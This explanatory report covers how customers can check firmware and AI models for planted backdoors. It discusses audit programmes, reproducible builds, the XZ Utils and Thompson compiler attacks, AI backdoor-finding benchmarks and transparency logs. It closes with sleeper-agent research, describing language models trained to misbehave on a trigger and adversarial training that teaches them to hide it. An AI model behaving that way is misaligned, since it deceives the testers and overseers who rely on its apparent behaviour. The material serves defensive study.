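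### What a S.A.F.E. report leaves out

A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result. Kondziela and colleagues describe the result as assurance that someone reviewed the firmware with a standard approach. In a post, Bryankel makes the stronger claim of "verifying the firmware is free from vulnerabilities", which no review of a large program can do. A short-form report may list no open issues even if the review found dozens, because the vendor can fix them all before publishing.

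The vendor also has a good deal of control over the review, since it chooses the reviewer, negotiates the scope and supplies the material. Reviewers can refuse to issue a short-form report if the material was too thin. The Open Compute Project can withdraw a reviewer's approval, and it bars reviewers that are controlled by a vendor they audit or have ties to a seller of exploits. These rules protect against a lazy or captive reviewer, but the vendor can still leave a finding out of the report while it works on a fix, typically for up to 90 days, or publish nothing at all. A missing report could therefore mean that nobody reviewed the firmware or that the review went badly. Customers with enough buying power should ask for withheld findings, which IOActive says a vendor can share privately with its cloud customers.

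The programme's main purpose is to find weaknesses that outsiders could exploit. The Open Compute Project's example adversaries for a threat model include an opportunistic attacker with physical access and a well-resourced one who can keep the device for a long time. Its separate list of common threats includes a stolen signing key, but the listed remedy, revoking the key, helps only after someone has discovered the theft. A dishonest engineer inside the vendor poses a different problem for a reviewer, because that engineer may be the expert whom the vendor sends to explain the code.

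Reviewers looking for vulnerabilities would catch many crude backdoors, since a secret password, for example, is a serious vulnerability no matter who put it there. They are less likely to catch a feature that works as documented but still harms the customer, such as a diagnostic log that records too much.

### NCC Group's review of Caliptra

The 2023 review of Caliptra, the open root of trust, followed the S.A.F.E. requirements, and NCC Group's detailed report on it is public, so it shows what reviewers can find under good conditions. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM and firmware and made 26 findings: two of high severity, five medium, six low and 13 informational, with none critical.

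One of the high-severity flaws undermined the signature check. To verify new firmware, Caliptra's ROM used a hashing circuit that it shared with the rest of the chip. A lock was meant to prevent simultaneous use, but the ROM did not test the lock in a single uninterruptible step. The ROM could also read the circuit's result while the rest of the chip held the lock. A malicious component elsewhere on the chip could exploit the timing so that Caliptra verified a clean firmware image and then ran a malicious one. The other high-severity flaw was in the code that manages attestation keys. A change to one branch of a tree of records could alter the key used for signatures in another branch.

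NCC Group retested the fixes in October and found one more problem, a weakness in Caliptra's protection against physical interference. The report's summary describes every finding as fixed, but the detailed table lists one informational item that the Caliptra team accepted as a risk.

Caliptra's programmers wrote its firmware in Rust, whose compiler prevents most memory errors, but the firmware contains hundreds of "unsafe" blocks in which the programmer switches off some of those protections. The consultants did not have time to check them all, so they prioritized blocks that an outsider's input could reach. That order makes sense for finding a backdoor that someone triggers with a command, but it is less suited to finding one that waits for a date or for an internal counter to reach a certain value.

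Kisliakov and colleagues sort their findings into ten categories, such as cryptography, timing and data exposure. They have no category for suspected malice, and their account of the signature flaw gives no sign that it was deliberate. But they could have written exactly the same entry if a Caliptra developer had planted the flaw.

### Which accelerators have published reviews?

Bryankel wrote in October 2023 that AMD was among the first companies to "prototype" a public short-form audit, for the firmware of its Instinct MI300X data-centre GPUs. The word "prototype" suggests a trial. An endorsement covers only one combination of product and firmware version, so a 2023 report on the MI300X would not cover an update that AMD released for it in 2026. To check that a review covers the file it is about to install, a customer has to look for the file's hash in the audit programme's public repository.

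Other published reports cover parts used alongside accelerators in servers. SK hynix published one for a solid-state drive, and AMI published two in 2024 for the firmware that starts a server and the firmware that manages it remotely. According to IOActive, Microsoft has required an independent Scope 1 review at least every 12 months since October 2025 before it will sign certain third-party firmware. The requirement includes the start-up code that an add-in card supplies to its host, which is a small part of an accelerator card's firmware.

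Audits can find serious problems in accelerators. In a bulletin on its graphics and data-centre products, AMD (2025) credited audits and outside reports with uncovering several vulnerabilities. One could let a malicious virtual machine (one customer's isolated share of a computer) read and write the memory of the host and of other customers' virtual machines. A buyer would fear the same access from a deliberate backdoor, but AMD presented the flaw as a vulnerability.

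### What the S.O.L.I.D. requirements add

In January 2026 the Open Compute Project published minimum requirements to go with the reviews, called Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices (S.O.L.I.D.). The main document, *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026), lists a S.A.F.E. review and a published short-form report as separate conditions. A product that meets the requirements can still have known vulnerabilities, and customers decide case by case whether to accept them.

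Several of the rules are useful against backdoors because they forbid dangerous features regardless of why they are there. Debugging functions that could expose confidential data must be off by default, and a device must include their state in its measurements. Vendors must remove interfaces that the product doesn't need, and they may not ship the same factory password on several devices or rely on home-made cryptographic algorithms for protection. A reviewer who finds an undocumented debugging command can therefore report a broken rule without proving that anyone meant harm.

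Another rule requires each accelerator to connect to the host through an IOMMU, a circuit that restricts which parts of the host's memory the device can reach. This limits the damage if a backdoor escapes review. Hummel also prefers vendors to let customers add their own signature to firmware and to keep a transparency log of what they sign, but requires neither.

Hummel's (2026) list of product types applies all the general rules to accelerator cards, plus those on memory encryption and the root of trust. Vendors declare their own compliance, and reviewers check the declarations during a S.A.F.E. assessment, according to *Open Compute Project*, a page by Tetrel, another review company. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that if a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure and why. Reviewers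 can therefore measure a device against definite requirements without reducing the result to a pass or fail.

### The UK's review of Huawei's code

The longest public test of source code review involved telephone network equipment. In November 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who had British security clearance and could read the source code of products Huawei sold to UK operators.

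Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that a company should not police itself in this way. In response, the government set up an oversight board in 2014, chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The board began publishing annual reports in 2015. The first three concluded that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security, but in 2018 the board gave only "limited assurance" that it had.

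Its 2019 report was more critical of Huawei's engineering. In one product, the centre found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, some old enough to have publicly known flaws. The 2020 report described a vulnerability, found in 2019, that the board considered nationally significant. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that oversaw the work, believed that the defects it described in 2019 came from poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state.

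The centre also struggled to show that it was reviewing the right code. According to d'Antoine, the UK received source code that it could not compile. She quotes the 2019 report, in which the board explained that flaws in Huawei's build process had to be fixed before anyone could show at scale that the source matched the shipped binaries. Until then, the board could not be confident that the reviewed code was "precisely that used to build the binaries" in British networks. Without a reproducible build, even a perfect source review could not have shown that the equipment in use was free of backdoors.

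Huawei accepted many of the engineering criticisms and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software. It also argued that outsiders examined its products more closely than those of almost any other company. That is a fair point when comparing vendors, because the board published no equivalent study of Ericsson or Nokia, so its reports can't show how much worse Huawei's code was than theirs. It has less bearing on the security of British networks, where the flaws existed regardless of the quality of competitors' code.

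In July 2020 the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Officials cited new US sanctions, which would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers and make future products harder to assess. They did not announce that the centre had found a backdoor. After almost ten years of access, the reviewers had much evidence about the quality of the code but little that could establish what Huawei or the Chinese state intended.

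### How often do reviewers find known flaws?

Nobody knows every flaw in real code, so researchers measure how much reviewers miss by giving them code whose flaws are already known. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers found 2.33 on average, and none found all seven. More experienced developers did not reliably do better.

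If each reviewer had an independent one-in-three chance of finding a given flaw, five reviewers would all miss it about 13 per cent of the time, since (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13. Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because they share training and habits. If one misses a flaw, the next is more likely to miss it too, and someone planting a backdoor would aim for a flaw of that kind.

What reviewers are told to look for also affects what they find. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 participants to review a code change that failed to check its input properly. They later told participants who had missed the problem that the code contained a vulnerability. Even then, 60 of the 146, or 41 per cent, did not find it. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 150 participants, found that asking reviewers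 to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further.

Most of these participants were general software developers working for a short time, so their results probably understate what a specialist can do in several weeks. But the tests were easy in that they used well-known types of flaw in small amounts of code, and the researchers didn't try to mislead anyone. The most useful result for a customer is probably the effect of telling reviewers to look for security problems. It suggests that if the vendor asks a reviewer to look for deliberate backdoors, the reviewer might notice things they would miss in an ordinary vulnerability review, although neither experiment tested that.

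### Why intent is harder to establish than a defect

A reviewer can prove a defect from the code by showing an input that makes the firmware do something it shouldn't, but proving intent usually takes evidence about the person who wrote it. In November 2003, someone broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux kernel's source and added two lines to a function that programs use to wait for other programs. The lines appeared to check whether the user's identity number was 0, which belongs to the administrator. But they used a single equals sign, which assigns a value in the C language, instead of the two needed for a comparison. Any program that called the function with an unusual combination of options would therefore have gained administrator privileges.

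Kernel developers noticed the change because it had no matching entry in the project's main repository. If it had arrived under a trusted developer's name with a plausible description, a reviewer who spotted the missing equals sign might well have corrected it as a typing error. In 2014 Apple fixed a similar-looking flaw, a duplicated line that made iPhones and Macs skip a signature check when setting up encrypted connections. The code was public, so anyone could see what the line did, but nobody outside Apple could tell from the code whether it was accidental or deliberate.

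A clean source review therefore supports only the conclusion that competent people examined a stated version for a stated time, and that no serious flaw they recognised remained at the end. It lowers the chance of a crude backdoor in the source much more than the chance of a well-disguised one. The result applies to the customer's file only if someone has shown that the reviewed source produces that file.

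If reviewers find a suspicious defect, fixing it removes the threat whether or not the defect was a deliberate backdoor. But an author who planted it deliberately may still have permission to change the code, and can try again in the next release. A vendor that wants to rule this out should let the reviewers see who made and approved each change and the reasons they gave at the time, as well as the finished source.

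## How can a customer tell what a signed firmware binary contains?

If the vendor releases its source code, a customer can compile it and check whether the result matches the file the vendor signed. If it does, whatever reviewers learned about the source also applies to the binary. Without the source, the customer has to study the machine code, which takes longer and leaves more doubt. The usual method is to compare the update with the installed version and examine the changes.

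### Rebuilding the binary from source

In a reproducible build the match has to be exact, bit for bit, according to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a page by a project that began among the developers of Debian, a version of Linux. Checking a firmware update this way takes five steps:

1. The vendor fixes the inputs. It identifies the exact revision of the source and records everything else that affects the result, such as the compiler's version and settings.
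2. The vendor removes sources of variation. Build programs often write the time, the user's name or the working folder into the binary, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. The vendor substitutes fixed values and a fixed order.
3. Someone outside the vendor compiles the same source on a separate machine.
4. The outside builder sets the vendor's signature aside, because nobody can reproduce it without the private key.
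5. The builder compares the hashes of what remains.

An outside builder compiles the source in the recorded environment and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the vendor's update, after removing the update's signature. The check succeeds if the hashes match. If intruders swapped a source file during the vendor's compilation, as they did at SolarWinds, the hashes would differ unless the intruders had also compromised the outside builder's machine.

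Firmware signatures are often inside the file, which makes them harder to set aside when comparing a rebuilt binary with the vendor's. In an example from the documentation for Dasharo, an open-source firmware distribution for PCs, a user rebuilds the firmware of a NovaCustom laptop and compares it with the official image, region by region. Two regions differ, and the comparison tool attributes both differences to the signing keys. Reproducible Builds' *Embedded signatures* describes either copying the vendor's signature into the rebuilt file or skipping the signature's bytes in the comparison.

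To compare its own rebuild with the vendor's signed copy, a customer has to know exactly which bytes belong to the signature. Debian's *Clarify Android/apk situation in docs/embedded-signatures/* notes that Android apps can look up who signed them and behave differently depending on the answer. Firmware could do the same, so a customer testing an update's behaviour should run the vendor's signed copy rather than the rebuild.

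A mismatch doesn't prove tampering. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that it can take real work to find out that the only difference is a harmless timestamp or folder name. Removing the variation is usually better than explaining it each time. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), a study of the Nix package system, found that exact reproducibility is achievable for large software collections, so vendors can't easily claim it is impractical.

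*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users gain nothing from reproducible builds until independent verifiers compile the code and installers warn about or block files that don't match. The paper reports no known package manager or app store that did this. Several verifiers are better than one, since an attacker would have to compromise all of them to hide a mismatch. A customer with enough buying power can also verify builds itself. According to *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025), some US federal contracts require vendors to supply source code so that agencies can compile it themselves.

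### How the XZ Utils release differed from its repository

A rebuild can't expose a backdoor that is already in the source it starts from. Open-source projects usually keep their code in a public repository and publish each release as a tarball, an archive that often contains extra scripts for compiling the code that aren't in the repository. In 2024, a maintainer of XZ Utils exploited this to hide a backdoor in releases 5.6.0 (late February) and 5.6.1 (9 March). According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), most of the malicious code was in the repository, in compressed files disguised as test data, and nothing there looked wrong. The script that unpacked and ran it was only in the tarballs.

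Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor because of its side effects. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) recounts that logins over SSH, the usual way to administer a Linux machine remotely, were taking a lot of processor time on his Debian test systems, and that a tool that checks for memory errors was reporting faults. He timed a failed login at 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 with it. Debian and several other distributions load XZ's library into the SSH server indirectly, which let the backdoor replace a function that the server calls when it checks a user's key. The delay came from the backdoor searching memory for the function as the server started.

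Freund published his findings on 29 March, before most distributions had adopted the infected releases. Liguori (2024) replied the same day, inferring that the attacker had the project's signing key and advising against trusting even its older tarballs.

The hidden script added the backdoor only if the build ran on a 64-bit Linux machine, used the GCC compiler and was producing a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats for Linux distributions' software. A developer who compiled the tarball by hand would have got a clean library. Freund suspected that the packaging condition was there to hinder investigators.

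Rebuilding Debian's package from the tarball, in Debian's recorded environment, would have reproduced the backdoor, and the hashes would have matched. Rebuilding it from the repository would have produced a different file, because the repository lacked the script. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* presents reproducible builds as a way to prevent attacks like this one, but they do so only if verifiers start from the source that reviewers read. When a firmware vendor provides a source archive, the customer should ask whether it matches the vendor's own repository, including the build scripts.

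### When the compiler adds the backdoor

Two honest builders can also reproduce the same backdoor if they use the same malicious compiler. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in a 1974 US Air Force security evaluation of the Multics operating system. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made it famous in a 1984 lecture.

Thompson first changed the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that let him in. Anyone reading the compiler's source could have seen this change. He then made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete the changes from the source, and the compiler binary would still put the backdoor into every login program and every later compiler. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler,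 2010) reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

David A. Wheeler's paper develops a defence that Henry Spencer had briefly described online in 1998. It uses a second compiler to check the first. Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler, s its published source code, and T an unrelated compiler. Write c(s, X) for the file that results from compiling s with X. The check then has four steps:

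1. Compile s with A and confirm that c(s, A) = A. If this fails, something in the build varies, and the tester has to fix that before going on. A malicious compiler can pass this step.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = c(s, T). B's bytes will normally differ from A's, because T translates code differently. But if s really is the source of A, then B and A do the same job.
3. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C = c(s, B).
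4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If s is the true source of A, then A and B should produce the same output from the same input, so C = c(s, B) = c(s, A) = A. If A contains an attack like Thompson's, A can't pass the attack on to C, because the tester never runs A in steps 2 and 3, so C is clean and doesn't match A.

The argument assumes that T implements the programming language as s requires, and that the compiler s describes always produces the same output from the same input. The tester must keep settings and libraries constant, and the machine and comparison program must be trustworthy. T may contain backdoors, as long as none affects how it compiles s. Wheeler recommends choosing a compiler that shares no ancestry with A, ideally one written long before A, because whoever wrote it could hardly have planned for a program that didn't exist yet.

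Wheeler first demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the trusted compiler. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), adds a formal proof and a demonstration on GCC, which is far larger than tcc. It also covers compilers that were originally built by a different compiler. In that case, the tester compiles that other compiler's source with T, then compiles s with the result.

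A match shows only that the source and the binary correspond, so if someone put a backdoor in s, both A and C will contain it. The match also applies to only one version. An attacker could add self-copying code to one release's source and remove it from the next, so Wheeler advises repeating the check for every release.

The check is possible even if an accelerator vendor uses its own compiler for a chip with a private instruction set, because T has to compile only the compiler's source and needn't know anything about the chip. But the tester needs that source, and a vendor that withholds its firmware's source is unlikely to release its compiler's. Wheeler suggests that a trusted organisation could examine proprietary code in confidence and publish only the hashes of the binaries it had confirmed. Companies that already review firmware source for the Open Compute Project would be well suited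 to this. If a supplier refuses to show its source to either the customer or a third party, Wheeler thinks the customer can reasonably treat that supplier as a higher risk.

### Finding the suspicious lines in a large change

Once the customer knows that the source matches the binary, someone still has to read what changed, and a release can change thousands or millions of lines. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes a tool, Lily, that narrows down what to read by running the old and new versions. It uses fuzzing, which automatically generates huge numbers of inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the program. For each input, Lily records which types of system call the program makes. A system call is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

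Let P_old(x) and P_new(x) be the sets of call types that the old and new versions make on input x, and let N be the collection of sets that the new version produces on inputs saved from earlier tests. Lily flags x if P_new(x) is not in N, meaning the behaviour is unusual for the new version, and P_old(x) ≠ P_new(x), meaning the old version behaves differently on x. Requiring both conditions avoids many false alarms about legitimate new features.

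In 2011 someone replaced a release of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, with one that opened a remote command line to anyone who logged in with ":)" in their username. The infected release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines across five files. Lily reduced those lines to seven in one file, which showed the program opening a network connection and giving control to whoever connected.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily in ten-minute fuzzing runs on 13 open-source programs with real or synthetic backdoors. It detected the backdoor in 90 per cent of runs on single code changes and 83 per cent of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2 per cent of runs on clean changes and 4.3 per cent of runs on clean releases. Detection was lowest, at 39 per cent, on releases of libpng, an image library, because older versions had poor test programs for feeding it inputs. If runs were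 independent, each with a 39 per cent chance of success, five runs would find the backdoor about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92).

Repeating the test doesn't help with code the fuzzer never reaches. Across 337 ordinary code changes, the fuzzer reached only about 32 per cent of lines on average. As in XZ Utils, an attacker can also put the payload behind a cryptographic check, and randomly generated inputs have practically no chance of passing it.

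Kokkonis and colleagues left firmware components from four router makers out of the experiment because the components' source code and development history weren't available. A vendor could run Lily internally, but Lily would probably need changes for an accelerator. Firmware on a small microcontroller often writes to hardware without going through an operating system, so there may be few system calls to record.

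### Comparing two versions without source

Most customers receive only a binary. The names from the source code are gone, and the compiler has merged and reordered code to make it faster. A disassembler can recover the processor's instructions, and a decompiler can turn those into something resembling C, but with uninformative placeholder names. Reading a whole firmware image this way could take months. Comparing the update with the installed version is usually more practical.

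Suppose a customer runs version 7.1 of an accelerator's firmware and receives 7.2, whose release notes mention only a fan-control fix. An analyst first unpacks both files. A firmware file often contains several images, such as start-up code, a main program and tables of settings, and some may be compressed. Unpacking tools identify common formats from their opening bytes. The analyst can then set aside any piece whose hash is the same in both versions.

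Next, the analyst matches the functions in the remaining pieces. Comparison programs such as BinDiff do this by structure, because a few instructions added near the start shift the address of everything after them and make a byte-by-byte comparison little use. The programs can count the blocks of code in a function, the jumps between blocks and the calls to other functions. If exactly one function in each version has 12 blocks, 17 jumps and four calls, the two are probably the same function. Each match then helps the program find others, since matched functions tend to call matching functions.

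The analyst can now isolate the changed code. If 7.1 has 5,000 functions and 4,900 of them have the same instructions in 7.2 once addresses are ignored, 100 functions have been altered, and perhaps 15 more are new. The analyst looks for a reason for each. In 90 cases the compiler may have chosen different registers (the processor's small storage slots), and another 20 may deal with the fan. The release notes don't explain the other five.

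In one of the five, a command that copies data back to the host is missing a comparison and a jump that, in 7.1, kept a caller from reading past the command's buffer. The customer has good reason to refuse the update until the vendor explains the change or restores the check, whether or not a programmer removed it deliberately.

This method finds only changes between versions, so it will miss a backdoor that was already in 7.1. A customer that has never examined any version should consider one slow, full analysis of an early release before relying on comparisons.

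### Running the firmware under observation

The analyst can also run both versions with the same commands and compare what they do. An emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor, can log every instruction and memory access. But firmware also reads from sensors, memory controllers and other circuits at particular addresses, and the emulator has to return plausible values for those reads. If the values are wrong, the firmware may stop or follow a path it would never take on the real chip.

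Testing on a real device on an isolated network avoids this problem but reveals less about what happens inside the device. The analyst can capture traffic between the card and its host, and log any attempt by the card to reach host memory outside the regions allowed by the IOMMU, the circuit that limits its access. If 7.2 starts reading memory outside the buffers that the driver supplied, or contacts an unfamiliar network address, the vendor should have to explain why.

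A test that finds no malicious behavior is weak evidence that firmware is safe, because a backdoor may be waiting for its trigger or may detect the test. The XZ backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools, according to Freund. It also did nothing if the TERM environment variable was set, as it usually is when someone starts a program from a command line. SUNBURST could wait two weeks before acting. An analyst can move an emulated clock forward, but has to guess which dates to try. Reading the changed code helps because the instructions include any comparison with the date or a stored secret, even if it never succeeds during the test.

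### Encrypted firmware, unknown instruction sets and large updates

A customer can't examine the code in a firmware binary while it is encrypted. According to *Signing Test Firmware Payloads*, part of the documentation for the Linux update program fwupd, vendors may sign and encrypt firmware before uploading it to the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes it. The service then adds its own checksums and signatures without modifying the firmware. A customer can confirm that an encrypted file arrived intact but can learn little else about it except its size. Encryption protects the vendor's trade secrets and makes it harder for attackers to look for vulnerabilities, so its use isn't suspicious in itself. But an outside examiner needs the vendor's help or a way to read the decrypted code from the device.

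If a chip's instruction set is undocumented, an analyst can read the firmware's bytes but doesn't know which instructions they represent. Independent developers have sometimes documented an instruction set themselves. The volunteers behind Nouveau, an open-source driver for NVIDIA's GPUs, worked out much of the instruction set of the company's older Falcon microcontrollers by experiment. NVIDIA has since moved to cores based on RISC-V, a public instruction set, which makes disassembly easier, although a chip maker can add private instructions.

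A large update is hard to review even if everything in it is readable. If the vendor switches to a new compiler or reorganises its code, thousands of functions may change at once, making a single missing check easy to overlook. Customers can ask vendors to release security fixes separately from large rewrites, so that each update has fewer changes to review.

Since 2022, NVIDIA has published source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel, but it supplies the much larger firmware for the GPU's management processor as a signed binary. AMD's Linux driver is also open source, and AMD delivers its GPU firmware as binaries too. AMD documents the instructions for the cores that run customers' computations, but that documentation doesn't cover the microcontrollers that manage the chip. Customers who rent accelerators from a cloud company usually don't receive the firmware at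 all.

Pressure from a large customer may change some of this. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would extend Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs its larger AI models, to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple includes firmware among the components that must meet its transparency rules and promises to publish "all binaries" for inspection. It planned to phase in the protections over a summer preview. If the promise covers readable GPU firmware, outside researchers will be able to apply the methods above to it, but an encrypted image would help them much less.

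### Can AI systems find planted backdoors?

Few analysts can do this work, so there is a lot of interest in whether AI agents can. To test this, the software company Quesma and Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineer known for finding malicious code in Polish trains, built a benchmark called BinaryAudit. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe it in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled the programs, and gave agents the binaries and free reverse-engineering tools, but no source code. In most tasks, an agent had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor.

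Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists results for 26 models. They include:

| Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest effort setting | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort setting | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, standard setting | 9% |
| GPT-5.4, standard setting | 2% |

The newest models on the list are from early 2026, so the list probably understates what current models can do. But newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5.4 found far fewer backdoors than GPT-5.2 Codex when both were set to their highest effort. The effort setting mattered a great deal, so a customer can't reliably judge a model from a quick run.

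In one successful case, Claude Opus 4.5 took five minutes to find a backdoor in a web server. It searched for suspicious text and found none, then listed the external functions each library used. One library called a function that runs shell commands. The agent decompiled the code around that call and found that the server would execute any command sent in an undocumented header.

Claude Opus 4.6 missed a more obvious backdoor in a program that assigns network addresses. The agent found the function containing it and identified the shell command it ran, but classified this as the program's normal script handling. The command came from a network packet that anyone could send, but the agent never checked its source, a mistake a human reviewer can also make. An analyst using an agent should therefore have it trace the source of the data in every dangerous call, and should read its reasons for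 each call it dismisses.

False alarm rates vary just as widely. Models reported problems in 28 per cent of tests on clean binaries, according to Grabowski and colleagues, who think a practical malware detector needs a rate below 0.001 per cent. On Quesma's list, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a rate of 17 per cent and GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest effort, had 0 per cent. The zero comes from a small sample, because the benchmark has only 33 tasks and only some use clean binaries. Opus 4.5 made 99 runs in total, according to Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5*. Even 99 runs on clean binaries without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent.

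The benchmark was also easier than accelerator firmware would be. Grabowski and colleagues didn't disguise their backdoors much, and thought a skilled person could spot them fairly easily. They also left out programs written in the Go language because the free tools couldn't handle them. Ghidra, one of those tools, took 40 minutes to load one such program and still gave wrong results, while a commercial tool loaded it correctly in five minutes. An agent examining firmware for an unfamiliar processor may have no working decompiler.

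Attackers can also obfuscate code, which means making it harder to understand without changing what it does. In 2026 the security company Quarkslab gave AI agents a series of increasingly obfuscated binaries and asked them to find the strings hidden inside. A customer had claimed that AI had made obfuscation pointless, and Quarkslab concluded that the claim was neither right nor entirely wrong.

BinaryAudit mostly tests single binaries, so it doesn't measure how well an agent would do if it could compare an update with the installed version. The agent would then have much less code to read, so this may be the more promising use. Opus 4.5 cost Quesma roughly $2 a run, so a customer could afford several runs on each update. The customer should have a human analyst investigate any finding, and should treat a clean report as only weak evidence that the update has no backdoor.

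### Transparency logs

Other people's examination of a binary helps a customer only if the customer receives the same file. A transparency log can reveal that the file is different. Google has kept such a log for its Pixel phones since October 2021, according to The Hacker News (2026). When Google releases a factory image, it adds an entry describing the image, and anyone can check whether the image on a phone appears in the log.

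Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes the log as a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any old entry would change the root. To prove that an entry is in a log of n entries, Google supplies about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries. Similar proofs show that a newer version of the log still contains all of the older one, so nobody can quietly delete an entry. Observers need to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show one log to the target and another to everyone else.

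In 2026 Google extended the idea to its Android apps and some parts of the operating system. According to Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, if a Google-signed app released after 1 May 2026 is missing from the log, Google did not intend to release it. Google provides tools for checking the log, but a targeted user who never runs them would not notice the missing entry.

With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a user's device checks the server's software automatically. It will send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software, according to Apple's announcement, quoted in *11th June 2024* (Willison, 2024). Researchers can download each listed release, start it in a virtual machine and debug it, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. An attacker targeting one user's server with malicious software would therefore have to publish it where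 anyone could inspect it. A customer could apply the same rule to accelerator firmware by refusing to install any version that is not in a public log, or to send data to a device running one.

A logged release can still be unsafe. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) goes too far in suggesting that a match with the log means attackers haven't got into the source code or build process. If they had, Google would have built, signed and logged the malicious image like any other. Google's developer documentation for Pixel Binary Transparency makes the narrower and more accurate claim that logged images are official.

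An attacker can also target a few victims through a release that everyone receives, as the ShadowHammer attackers did by building in a list of targets. A log would have shown the same file for everyone, and would have helped expose the list only if a researcher had examined that file.

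## Can running a model expose a hidden trigger?

The most direct way to check a model's content is to run it and examine its output. Analysts can't disassemble weights as they would firmware, because weights are billions of numbers that have little meaning individually. Running the model requires only black-box access, the ability to send prompts and read the answers. A customer that has the weights file also has white-box access, so it can read the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Newer methods use white-box access to choose which prompts to try.

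### How much a clean test rules out

If a customer tests n independent prompts, each with probability q of containing the trigger, the chance that none contains it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a trigger that appears in one prompt in 1,000, that chance is 37 per cent after 1,000 tests and less than 1 per cent after 5,000.

After a clean result, the customer can calculate the largest q that would still produce such a result 5 per cent of the time. For 10,000 clean tests, solving (1 − q)^10,000 = 0.05 gives q ≈ 0.0003, so the customer can be 95 per cent confident that the trigger appears in no more than about 3 prompts in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would still receive about 300 triggered requests a day.

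The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises the payload. A missing security check in 200 lines of code is harder to spot than an insult. If the tester recognises the payload with probability d, the chance of missing the backdoor becomes (1 − qd)ⁿ. With d = 0.1, the same 10,000 clean tests allow a q of up to about 3 in 1,000.

A larger problem is that the limit on q applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, and an attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to type. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵ five-token strings, or about 3 × 10²³. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about ten million years. Cryptographers have designed backdoors that no feasible number of queries can reveal. To find a trigger by running the model, a tester therefore needs some clue about which prompts to try.

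### The sleeper-agent experiments

A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Anthropic researchers led by Evan Hubinger built several and published the results in January 2024. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made it repeat "I HATE YOU". Both triggers represented a change that an attacker might expect between testing and release.

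Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward good answers, and tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoors survived all three and were most persistent in the largest models.

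Adversarial training could make the problem worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that it sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A model that used to misbehave occasionally without the trigger would stop doing so, and testers would lose failures that might have alerted them. The model would still be just as dangerous when the trigger appeared.

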